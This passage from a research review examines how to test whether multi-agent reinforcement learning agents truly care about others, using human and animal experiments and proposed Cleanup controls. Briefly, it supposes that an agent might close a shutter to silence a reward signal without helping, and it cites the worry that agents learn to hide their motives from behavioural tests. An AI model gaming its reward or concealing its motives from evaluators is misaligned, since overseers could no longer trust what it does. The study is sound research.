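A case in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) is more revealing, because what the partner wants differs from what the score rewards. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice and tomato soup takes many extra moves, but a person may dislike onions and collect only tomatoes. An agent that had learned the onion strategy spoiled its human partner's tomato soup. An agent that cared what its partner wanted might have helped with the tomatoes even if that lowered the score, but only if it understood the preference. This agent may not have, because it had practised only with partners that made onion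 soup. A designer could test whether agents care what a partner wants by first training them to recognise a partner's preferences, then having them choose between the partner's preference and the score.

In 2025, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues still described smooth coordination with people as a significant open challenge in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They used *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. They trained human-like bots on a large set of human games as cheap and repeatable partners, and released 3,079 of the games.

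Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models a description of a game and up to two hours to write a program that could play it with unfamiliar partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play, and the finished programs ran without help from a model. In one Overcooked kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their usual partners and 36 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196, respectively.

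In Hanabi, an agent's score depends heavily on which unfamiliar partners it plays with. The last column of the table gives scores with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. The maximum score is 25.

| Player | With its own partner | With independent runs of the same method | With the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play agent trained to act more randomly | 24.5 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
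| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by such a program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.7 |

The agent in the second row coordinated almost perfectly with agents from other runs but very badly with the human-convention bot. An experiment that tests agents only with partners from other runs of the same training method can therefore miss a large failure.

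When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the models to maximise the self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. The programs' good behaviour with strangers thus came from the instruction and the models' skill at following it, and can be explained without any concern for the strangers.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Overcooked agents with 73 people. The best results came from varying both partners and kitchens during training. The researchers also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which requires some prediction of its partner's actions. The agent came to represent how skilled its partner was, and participants rated it the most adaptable of the agents they played with. Understanding a partner allows an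 agent to give useful help, but the agent can use that understanding only to raise its own score.

### Public-goods games with computer partners

When the participants are people, experimenters can remove the beneficiary and tell them so. They usually do this in a *public-goods game*, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the group.

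*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* includes a three-player game in which each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 per unit, and the other two together gain 0.8. If $w$ is the weight a player gives the others' money relative to her own, a player who understands this and gets nothing else out of contributing should contribute only if $0.8w > 0.6$, or $w$ is more than three quarters. People typically contribute around half their money in the first round of such games and less as the game goes on.

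In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban replaced all but one member of each group with computers and told the remaining player. Contributions could no longer benefit anybody else, yet players still contributed about 54% as much as people in ordinary groups. By this estimate, which the ordinary game alone could not have provided, confusion accounted for more than half of the cooperation in that game. The rest may have had a social motive.

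In their 2013 study, *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West compared the ordinary public-goods game with a "black box" version, in which players put in money and received a return without knowing that anyone else was involved. People contributed at similar levels in both. When Burton-Chellew and West made the benefit to others clearer, contributions fell.

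The later black-box study replaced the other players with virtual ones that made random choices. It used the payoffs of a real public-goods game, so any change in a player's contributions had to come from learning about her own returns. A reinforcement learning agent in Cleanup is in much the same position, because it isn't told the rules and learns only from its observations and rewards. Gridworld experiments could therefore use a similar control, keeping the same payoffs but replacing the other agents with scripted ones that have no interests. If the agent's behaviour develops in the same way, the presence of real beneficiaries made no difference.

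*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* varied whether players could see their own payoffs and whether they could see what others contributed. Contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others contributed. Most players also misunderstood the payoffs, and more than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible. The study concludes that apparent altruism in these games comes mostly from self-interested people who are confused and still learning to play.

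This conclusion is disputed. A team led by Wang made people pass a quiz about the incentives before they could play. The team reported that only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood the game, and argued that confusion could not explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the players in one of the team's two experiments still gave the wrong answer to an earlier study's comprehension question. They also found signs of confusion in how people contributed when their partners were computers. People can evidently pass a quiz without understanding the game, and the measured rate of misunderstanding depends on which question researchers use.

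People cooperate with machines for reasons other than confusion. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, players cooperated about 60% of the time when they and their opponent had contributed equally, even though they knew the opponent was a computer. The average across 130 single-round experiments was 47%, though these used different payoffs and procedures. The study suggests that people treated the computer as if it had made an effort, much as they would treat a person. Someone who usually cooperates out of concern for others may also cooperate with a computer out of habit, so cooperation with a machine doesn't show that their cooperation with people is selfish.

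### Dictator games and their critics

In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who cannot repay the gift, refuse it or retaliate. A giver who cares only about the money she keeps should give nothing. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of several hundred versions of the game found that people gave away 28% on average, and that a little over a third gave nothing.

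Critics suspected that dictators who gave money were still gaining something, such as looking good to the experimenter or avoiding feeling mean. In 1994, the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues used a procedure in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. About two thirds of the dictators gave nothing under this procedure.

In a 2007 experiment, John List varied the choices available to dictators. About 70% gave something in the standard version. That fell to about 35% when they could also take a dollar from the other person, and to about 10% when they could take up to five dollars. The cost of giving a dollar and its benefit to the recipient were the same in all three versions, so many of the givers in the standard version must have been responding to the choices on offer, perhaps because giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst thing one can do. Some people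 who could have taken everything did not, so they may still have had a weaker concern for the other person.

In a 2006 study, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators choose between playing the game with $10 and leaving with $9. If they left, the other person would never learn that there had been a game. About a third took the $9. Playing would have let them keep the full $10 or give the stranger some of it, so they seem to have been willing to pay a dollar to avoid disappointing someone who would know about the game.

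Designers can make all these changes in experiments with artificial agents. In the button game, an agent can affect the other agent's supply of apples only by giving away its own uneaten ones. Adding a second button that takes the other agent's apples would show whether the agent still gives when it has a selfish option. If the agent's reward depended on its reputation, the designer could also let it learn that nothing it does in a room hidden from the other agents affects its reputation, and then test it there.

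### Batson's easy escape

People may also help in order to relieve their own distress at seeing someone suffer. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981) by giving people an easier way to stop watching.

Participants watched a young woman called Elaine receive what they believed were real electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they refused, some would have to watch all ten rounds, while others had an easy escape and could leave after two. The researchers also tried to vary how much empathy people felt by telling them that Elaine's interests and values were like or unlike their own. Forty-four people took part, eleven in each condition.

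| | Easy escape: offered to help | Difficult escape: offered to help |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

People with less empathy usually left when they could, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to stop watching. Those with more empathy offered to take the shocks even when leaving was easy. If they had only wanted to relieve their own distress, leaving should have appealed to them too.

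The main weakness is that leaving the room may not end the distress. A person who feels strong empathy may expect to keep thinking about Elaine at home, so helping is still the best way to feel better. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker addressed this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. People with more empathy still tended to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues had raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that empathy makes us feel that the other person is partly ourselves, in which case helping is not purely for someone else. Batson's experiments make it unlikely that simple distress relief explains all such help, but they don't rule out every selfish motive.

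Yoshida and Man's last experiment, in which the Possessor reads the Partner's hunger from an expression, would suit an easy-escape test. A designer could add a shutter that hides the expression and calculate the reward as if a hidden Partner were well fed. Closing the shutter would then bring the same immediate relief as passing food, at no risk to the Possessor. An agent trained with both options would probably learn to use the shutter, because the reward depends on the signal and not on whether the Partner eats. It would be more informative to freeze an agent trained only to share food and then teach it, in a separate task, what the shutter does.

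### Rats that free a trapped companion

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011) that rats learned to open a narrow tube holding a trapped cagemate. Of 30 rats with a trapped companion, 23 came to open the tube regularly over twelve days. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When another tube held chocolate, rats typically opened both, and often left some chocolate for the rat they had freed.

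A rat might free a trapped rat to gain a companion. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the apparatus so that the door released the trapped rat into a separate space. The free rats kept opening the door. But they had learned to open it when doing so brought them company, so they may have continued partly out of habit.

Alan Silberberg and colleagues tested this explanation in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014) by varying when rats could meet the freed animal. Rats that had this contact from the start learned to open the door faster and faster, while rats that began without it did not show the same improvement, which suggests that contact was important for learning. But in 2020, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats would learn to release a companion from a pool of water even when they could not interact with it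 afterwards. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a rat trapped in a tube and a wet rat in a pool may differ in how much distress they show.

The order of training matters for artificial agents too. Researchers can remove the shared reward after training to see what behaviour persists, or train a new agent without it to see whether the reward was needed to learn that behaviour. Even if the new agent doesn't learn to cooperate, the first may have learned a real concern for its teammates from the shared reward, just as a person might learn to care about her colleagues while working on commission.

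### Toddlers who see someone else help

Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello asked whether toddlers want to be the one who helps or simply want the person to get help. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012), 36 two-year-olds watched an adult struggle to reach an object. In one group, the children could help. In another, a parent held the child back while a different adult helped. In the third, nobody helped.

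The researchers measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal. Afterwards, pupils were smaller in children who had helped than in children who saw no help, and just as small in children who had watched someone else help. If the children had wanted credit or a favour in return, watching someone else help should have been less satisfying than helping.

Relief of the child's own discomfort could also explain this result, since discomfort should fade once the problem is solved, whoever solves it. Pupil size also measures arousal, not what the child wants. But the experiment separates wanting an outcome from wanting to perform an act, a distinction that is easy to test in Cleanup. A designer could add a machine that sometimes cleans the river and let agents learn what it does. Agents with an interest in the others' apples would have no reason to clean while the machine did enough, and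 could do something else. Agents rewarded for each tile they cleaned would still have a reason to reach the waste before the machine did, even though the others would get just as many apples without their help.

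## Baselines and ablations needed for claims about human values

A person whose innate drives respond to the pain of people near her may come to care about people who will live in three hundred years, even though she will never witness their pain. If the compact generator hypothesis is right, learning has extended her concern well beyond what those drives respond to directly. An experiment with artificial agents is relevant to this hypothesis only if the agents can come to want something their reward did not already include.

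### What counts as value generation

A reward function *covers* something if changing that thing, while everything else stays the same, changes the reward. A reward for a partner's apples covers the partner's apples but not the partner's temperature. What matters is the function as the designer wrote it, before any part of it has learned. An agent has generated a value if:

- it pursues something that its reward function does not cover;
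- it does so by several means, including some that it never practised;
- it continues when it has good evidence that this brings no reward, at least until further training wears the tendency away;
- it lacked the tendency before it learned.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup gets 1 point for each apple it eats and half a point for each apple its partner eats, and loses points whenever it is cold itself. In training, the partner is never cold. Later the agent sees the partner shivering and leaves the orchard to light a fire. The only effect on apples is that the agent eats fewer. If it keeps doing things like this, it has a concern that was not part of its reward. An agent that invents a new way to bring its partner apples is still carrying out the reward it was given, because that reward already covered the partner's apples.

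An agent can generate a new value without caring about anyone. For example, it might come to like clean water for its own sake and go on cleaning after everyone else has left. An agent may also care about its partner only in ways that its reward already covered, in which case it has generated no new value. Evidence that simple drives plus learning produce human kindness would have to show both caring and value generation.

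What a reward covers is easy to overlook. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an "agent-and-pet" simulation in which an agent, without any explicit goal about others, gives up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet can move more. The agent's objective is to keep its future as varied as possible, and the simulation counts the pet's states as part of that future. Because a pet that can move adds variety, the objective covers the pet's freedom from the start.

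*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) presents a harder case. Each agent learns a model of its own reward, applies it to what it observes happening to the others, and feeds the result into a standard social reward such as inequity aversion. If being cold lowered an agent's own reward, its model would also assign a low reward to a partner being cold, even though no programmer had specified this. The agent would have learned that particular concern, but the designer would still have supplied the general concern for others by making the agent's reward depend on how they are doing. The compact generator hypothesis allows for innate drives of that sort, so such a result would support part of it.

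### Comparisons during training

*Individual reward* shows whether there is a dilemma for the drive to solve, with this learning algorithm and this number of agents. It deserves some tuning of its own, because adding a drive also changes the overall size of the rewards, and that alone can affect learning. Mohamed and colleagues included a control that rescaled each agent's own reward and used no information about the others. In their version of Harvest, a control that ignored the others had the highest Nash welfare of all. (Nash welfare is based on the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it falls towards zero if any agent ends up with nothing.)

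Shared team reward shows how much cooperation aligned incentives produce by themselves, provided that it gets as much tuning as the drive being tested, because searching over settings inflates the best one's score. Suppose twenty settings are equally good, and scores vary between runs as much as they did for Guo and colleagues in Clean Up with others' payoffs at half weight, where the standard deviation was 340. If researchers run each setting three times, the highest of the twenty averages can be expected to exceed the true mean by about 370 through luck alone.

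Mohamed and colleagues tuned every method on three random seeds, froze the chosen settings and trained again on eight new seeds. A *seed* fixes the random numbers in a run, so each new seed gives an independent repetition. For one of their methods, a weak social weight was enough on the tuning seeds in a game called Escape Room, but on the new seeds the agents reached only about half the best possible return.

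*A sweep of reward mixtures* guards against comparing a drive only with a weak baseline. A drive can outscore equal sharing and still do worse than a partial weight on others' payoffs, as the altruistic orientation did in Clean Up. In the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, the highest collective return in Clean Up, 1,530 apples, came from agents whose reward added a tuned weight on the others' recent payoffs. The poorest agent in those groups earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

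*A non-social bonus with the same timing and frequency* tests whether the drive's content matters. If cleaning a tile brings an agent an average of 0.4 points from the drive over the next 50 steps, the control gives it 0.4 points over the same period for each tile it cleans, whether or not anyone eats. Hughes and colleagues kept the content of their guilt penalty but delayed it, which removed its benefit. This control instead keeps the timing and removes the content. If it raises cooperation just as much, the agents did not need a reward tied to other agents to reach that level of cooperation.

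*A bonus computed from an unrelated agent's payoffs* checks for side effects of adding another, noisier reward. Researchers usually train on many copies of a game in parallel, so they can compute the bonus from the payoffs in a different copy. Its size and variability stay similar, but it doesn't depend on anything the agent does. If cooperation still rises, the drive is raising it through something other than the partners' success.

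One control gives the agent *knowledge of the partner's need without a motive to meet it*, which separates the effect of the motive from the effect of the information. Jaques and colleagues used such a control in their "visible actions" group, as did Yoshida and Man in their cognitive condition. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated Yoshida and Man's comparison with a hand-written planning program. In one task, helping meant fetching food, carrying it along a corridor and passing it to a hungry partner. The program always helped when the partner's hunger added to its own, and never when it could only read the partner's energy.

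Sanyal acknowledges that this result follows from the program's construction, since without the coupling the partner's energy could not affect the program's score. A more informative version would use a game in which a selfish agent has some use for information about the partner's energy. Sanyal did let the episode continue if the partner died, so the agent could not gain extra time by keeping the partner alive.

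An ablation with *no access to others' payoffs* is needed because a theory of the brain cannot assume such access. Prosocial rewards do fairly well under this ablation. In Clean Up, all the self-referenced agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained produced about as much as agents that could read the others' true rewards, or more. The self-referenced agents still had other advantages, because each received the others' observations and actions in training and could see the whole map in the main experiments. When agents saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, self-referenced inequity aversion failed, but a simpler benevolent preference still worked.

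### Tests after training

*Switching the drive off* tests whether agents help only because the drive rewards them for it. How to do this depends on the agent. Before every move, Sanyal's program calculates a score that includes the partner's hunger, so disconnecting the hunger from the score stopped the help at once. Feeding the program a wrong value for the partner's energy also stopped the help, while a sham change that left the connection intact did not. Deleting the reward code would not change how a trained policy network behaves, so that kind of agent has to learn that the drive is off.

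Learning this by helping and receiving no reward would also weaken the agent's tendency to help. One solution is to have the agent learn it only by watching. The agent sees players with grey badges eat and receives no reward from the drive, but doesn't have to choose whether to help them. A separate part of its network learns to predict reward, and the policy receives that prediction as an input. The researcher can then check that the prediction is right before letting the agent choose whether to help.

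Pairing the agent with *new partners* tests whether it has learned to help anyone or only to play its part in a familiar group. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that placing agents in different groups makes it possible to distinguish an agent's altruism from its private preferences. An agent that cleans only because it likes cleaning will do so in any group, while one that values the others' payoffs should clean less when the others cannot eat.

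*New needs and new kinds of beneficiary* are the only tests on this list that bear directly on value generation, because they involve something the reward did not cover. Mohamed and colleagues came close to such a test when they made apples worth twice as much to two of their five agents. No method gave those two agents more apples than the others. This was true even when the agents' reward included the true, doubled payoffs, so those agents were not responding to how much an apple was worth to the one that ate it. But the researchers trained new agents for this experiment, so it did not test how an existing concern extends to a new need.

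### What five explanations predict

Aligned incentives, reciprocity and caring can each explain a rise in cooperation after a designer adds a drive. Two other explanations are *easier learning* and *partner-specific habit*. In easier learning, the drive gives prompt, clear feedback on useful acts, and its social content does not contribute to the rise. In partner-specific habit, agents have learned a routine that fits the group they trained with.

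For comparisons during training, "yes" in the table means that agents cooperate about as much as agents with the drive. For tests after training, it means that the agent helps.

| Test | Aligned incentives | Easier learning | Reciprocity | Partner-specific habit | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: individual reward | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training: shared reward or best mixture | Yes | Only if its feedback is as clear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
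| Training: matched bonus for cleaning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Training: bonus from an unrelated group | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training: knowledge of need, no drive | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training: drive without access to payoffs | With good estimates | With good estimates | Yes | With good estimates | With good estimates |
| Afterwards: the agent knows the drive is off | No | Unclear | If partners can repay | Yes | Yes |
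| Afterwards: strangers it will not meet again | If the drive counts them | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Afterwards: a need the reward does not cover | No | Unclear | If partners can repay | No | Yes |
| Afterwards: a new kind of beneficiary that cannot repay | No | Unclear | No | No | If its concern is that wide |

Comparisons made during training can rule out reciprocity or show that a drive's content is unnecessary, but identifying caring requires a combination of later tests. For example, an agent with a fixed habit passes the test with the drive turned off but fails the test with strangers. Several explanations can also be true of the same agent. A well-timed signal may be how an agent comes to care, so if a drive makes learning easier, we can't clearly predict from that what the agent will do later.

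### A full design in Cleanup

The experiment tests whether a crude reward for other agents' visible pleasure, combined with learning, produces a wider concern for their welfare. Five agents play Cleanup for 1000 steps. A player turns yellow for a few steps after eating an apple, and a "smile drive" gives an agent a small reward whenever it sees another player turn yellow.

Before joining a group, every agent spends time alone. It learns to eat and to clean, and also that it sometimes turns blue with cold, which costs it 0.2 points a step until it pulls a lever that heats a hut. Nobody gets cold during group training. There are seven conditions:

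| Condition | Reward in addition to the agent's own payoff | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | None, with smiles hidden | Shows whether selfish learners fail |
| Visible smiles | None | Knowledge without a motive |
| Team | Others' apples at full weight | Aligned incentives |
| Mixture | Others' apples at the best weight from a sweep | Aligned incentives that are easier to learn from |
| Smile drive | Others' visible smiles | The hypothesis |
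| Cleaning bonus | Fixed pay for cleaning, with the smile drive's timing, frequency and average size | Prompt feedback without social content |
| Smiles elsewhere | Smiles in a parallel game | Side effects of an extra reward |

For each condition, the researchers test 20 settings on three seeds, then freeze the best setting and train 20 new groups with it, for 560 runs in all. Fast simulators have made this practical. Guo and colleagues completed a billion steps of the two-agent game Coins within three hours, compared with about 150 hours in one older setup. At three hours a run, the 560 runs would take about nine days on eight processors, whereas one processor at the older speed would need more than nine years. Runs of Cleanup would take longer because it is slower to simulate than Coins.

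During training, the researchers record collective return, equality, tiles cleaned and the return of the poorest agent. They then freeze the policies and run the main test. Another player sits in an unheated hut, blue with cold, and cannot reach the lever that heats it. Pulling the lever takes the agent about ten steps, enough time to eat two apples. Heating the hut doesn't free the other player, bring it apples or turn it yellow, and the episode ends before it could return the favour. If the cold would otherwise last 50 steps, the other player loses 10 points, so an agent should pull the lever if it gives the other player's welfare more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own. With cold spells of 20 and 10 steps, the threshold rises to a half and then to equal weight. Using all three lengths allows the researchers to detect weak concern as well as strong.

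Several checks make the result interpretable. Agents must reliably heat the hut when they are cold themselves, or a failure to help would show only that they had forgotten how. They should ignore a hut that contains a blue crate, or they may be responding only to the colour. An agent that has suffered from cold while alone may also find any blue player unpleasant to see. Every condition includes the same time alone, so this spillover should affect all of them, and the comparison with the cleaning-bonus groups accounts for it.

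The main measure is how often agents heat the hut for another player. The researchers average it within each group because the five members learned together and are not independent. If these averages have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 20 groups per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points. With eight groups per condition, the difference would have to be about 30 points for the same chance. The researchers commit in advance to the prediction that groups with the smile drive will heat the hut for another player at least 20 points more often than both the cleaning-bonus groups do and they themselves do for a crate.

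It would count against the hypothesis if the smile-drive groups cleaned well, earned as much as the best mixture and heated the hut for themselves, but helped a cold player no more than the cleaning-bonus groups did. That would mean the drive had produced cooperation without the wider concern. With a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, a difference near zero would rule out the predicted difference of 20 points.

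If the mixture groups helped as often as the smile-drive groups, the wider concern would not depend on this drive. If agents on individual reward also helped as often, that would support Millidge's view that basic empathy arises without a social drive. The researchers should then test the groups that pass with strangers, with an animal that eats no apples, and on the watching lesson with grey badges. To check that lesson, they should have agents learn by watching that some apples have become worthless. Agents that keep picking those apples are not using what they learned, so their continued help would mean little. Finally, the researchers can restart training without the drive and record how long the help lasts, since an attachment that disappears within a few episodes is a poor model of a human value.

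### Comparisons in published studies

No study has run anything like the full set. The table gives the main comparisons in eight of them.

| Study | Individual reward | Shared or mixed reward | Non-social bonus | Knowledge without motive | Payoffs hidden | Drive removed or misdirected | New partners or needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues (2018) | Yes | No | No, but delayed the drive | No | No | No | No |
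| Jaques and colleagues (2018) | Yes | Tuned weight | No | Yes | Yes, in one version | No | No |
| Leibo and colleagues (2021) | Yes | Equal shares | No | No | No | No | New partners |
| Wei and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Equal shares, untuned | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yoshida and Man (2025) | Yes | The drive is itself a mixture | No | Yes | Yes, in the last experiment | Untrained decoder | No |
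| Guo and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Five weights | No | No | No | No | Only to check the games |
| Mohamed and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Tuned weight | Rescaled own reward | No | Yes | No | Unequal tastes, after retraining |
| Sanyal (2026) | Yes | Sweep of the coupling | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Controls have improved since 2018, and researchers now often test whether agents need the others' payoffs. Studies still lack a matched-bonus control, though it would be easy to run. They also lack any test of a need that the reward did not cover, which matters most for claims about human values.

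### From a full pass to human values

If the smile-drive agents pass every test, they would show that one simple drive plus one learning algorithm can produce a concern wider than the drive. That would be an important result because it would refute the claim that this is impossible, but it would not show that human values arise the same way.

One reason is that the designer chose to make yellow players rewarding and not irritating, while the hypothesis needs an explanation of how a genome builds such a drive into a brain. Wang and colleagues evolved their intrinsic rewards, but under rules that tied a reward network's success to the group. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) suggests a different approach, in which an agent would use its dealings with others to infer how much empathy to have, so that the degree of concern could "emerge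 from interaction dynamics". A practical reason to want this is that, in the same work, an agent with a fixed empathy setting of 0.6 lost heavily to a selfish partner. But a designer would still have to put a term for the other's welfare in the agent, so learning would determine only the strength of the concern.

The worlds are also tiny. A few huts and an orchard give an agent very little to generalise over, and concerns such as honesty or loyalty need language, memory and a social life that lasts for years. Results may not carry over even between small worlds. Sanyal's program rescued its partner when the cost of living was low, but at medium and high cost, none of the coupling strengths he tested produced a rescue in time. A drive that works in Cleanup might have no effect in a harsher game, or a much larger effect in a richer one.

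The most serious gap is the lack of a match to human patterns. Many drives might pass the hut test, so passing it would not show which of them, if any, people have. To choose between them, researchers would need drives that lead to different predictions about people, including their failings. Two results they could test are the drop in dictator-game giving when people can also take, and the failure of anonymous groups in Clean Up. A drive that reproduced these results without being designed to, and also produced a wider concern, would be much better evidence than one that only made agents kind. Researchers could also compare the order in which concerns appear during training with the order in which they appear in children.

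Researchers draw different conclusions from results of this kind. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* cites work on homeostatic coupling and concludes that extending an agent's self-regulation to include others "appears to facilitate the emergence of care". Sanyal, who reproduced the same contrast between observing and coupling, makes no claim about empathy or altruism and warns that prosociality in artificial systems is "easy to trivialize". Sanyal's reading is safer because the designers had put the partner's hunger into the agents' own regulation, and nobody checked whether the agents would respond to any other need.

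### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax, a research company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, has perhaps the most ambitious current plan for using multi-agent games to teach agents to share goals. Its *Align to flourish* defines all alignment between individuals as "a matter of shared fundamental goals". Softmax calls alignment "organic" when members of an interdependent group come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. It contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system follows rules or a person's wishes, and which fails when the rules or the person are wrong. Softmax plans to get small groups of agents to align in simple game-like worlds, then larger groups, and eventually groups that include humans.

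Softmax's main example is the body, whose cells, it says, share the goal of the organism's flourishing. Cells can share a goal in this sense without caring about one another. Softmax does sometimes use the stronger word "care", and its *Media* page lists a November 2025 podcast appearance by Shear under the title "Building AI That Actually Cares".

The training methods resemble those in the studies above. The description of Metta AI, the open-source code behind this work, refers to a "reward-sharing mechanism mimicking familial bonds", in which pairs of agents range from close kin to unrelated. The project's hypothesis is that social dynamics "akin to love" are crucial for cooperative AI. Bloomin's talk about the same approach, *Metta Learning*, also says that it uses reward sharing and is inspired by kin selection. If close kin share rewards, aligned incentives predict that they will help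 each other. But because kinship varies, researchers could run a good test by letting agents see each pair's kinship score and measuring how much they help players whose score is zero. Help that rises and falls exactly with the score would point to incentives. It would be more interesting if an agent gave up some of its own reward to help a player that it knew was unrelated and that could not repay it.

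Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a set of games that measure how good a teammate an agent is. In the first, Cogs vs Clips, agents gather resources and defend a colony on an asteroid, communicating only through movement and emoji-like signals. The benchmark draws teams at random from a population of agents and looks for agents whose teams do better than others. Random teams are a sound check against habits that work only with particular partners. But "teams get a collective score", so a high rank shows skill at earning a shared reward with unfamiliar partners. Softmax leaves developing shared goals and values, and play with human participants, for later. A simple addition would be to strand a teammate that can no longer add to the score and see which agents go back for it.

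Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, argues for this kind of training on behalf of the company. The essay discusses a poll in which everyone survives if most people press blue, and otherwise only those who pressed red survive. Language models often leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and towards red when they reasoned at length, though Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording alter the answers. As a remedy, Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", which would reward agents for reasoning well about one another and for maintaining cooperation that "survive[s] contact with incentives". A reward for cooperation is itself an incentive, so the obvious test is whether the cooperation continues after that reward ends. Agarwal also admits that agents in such worlds may get better at hiding their motives, which would make every behavioural test in this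 section harder to trust.

By November 2026, Softmax's home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, was inviting people to enter their own coding agents in competitive leagues, while still describing the research as a study of how agents learn "when and how to share goals". The company's definition of organic alignment suggests the most relevant experiment. Such alignment is supposed to arise among agents that depend on one another, and in Cogs vs Clips no agent can succeed alone. Researchers could train a team under those conditions, then make one member able to succeed alone and score it separately. If it kept looking after the others, the shared goal would have persisted even though the agent no longer needed the team. If it stopped, the team's earlier success would be a poor guide to how a very capable AI system would treat people whose help it no longer needed.
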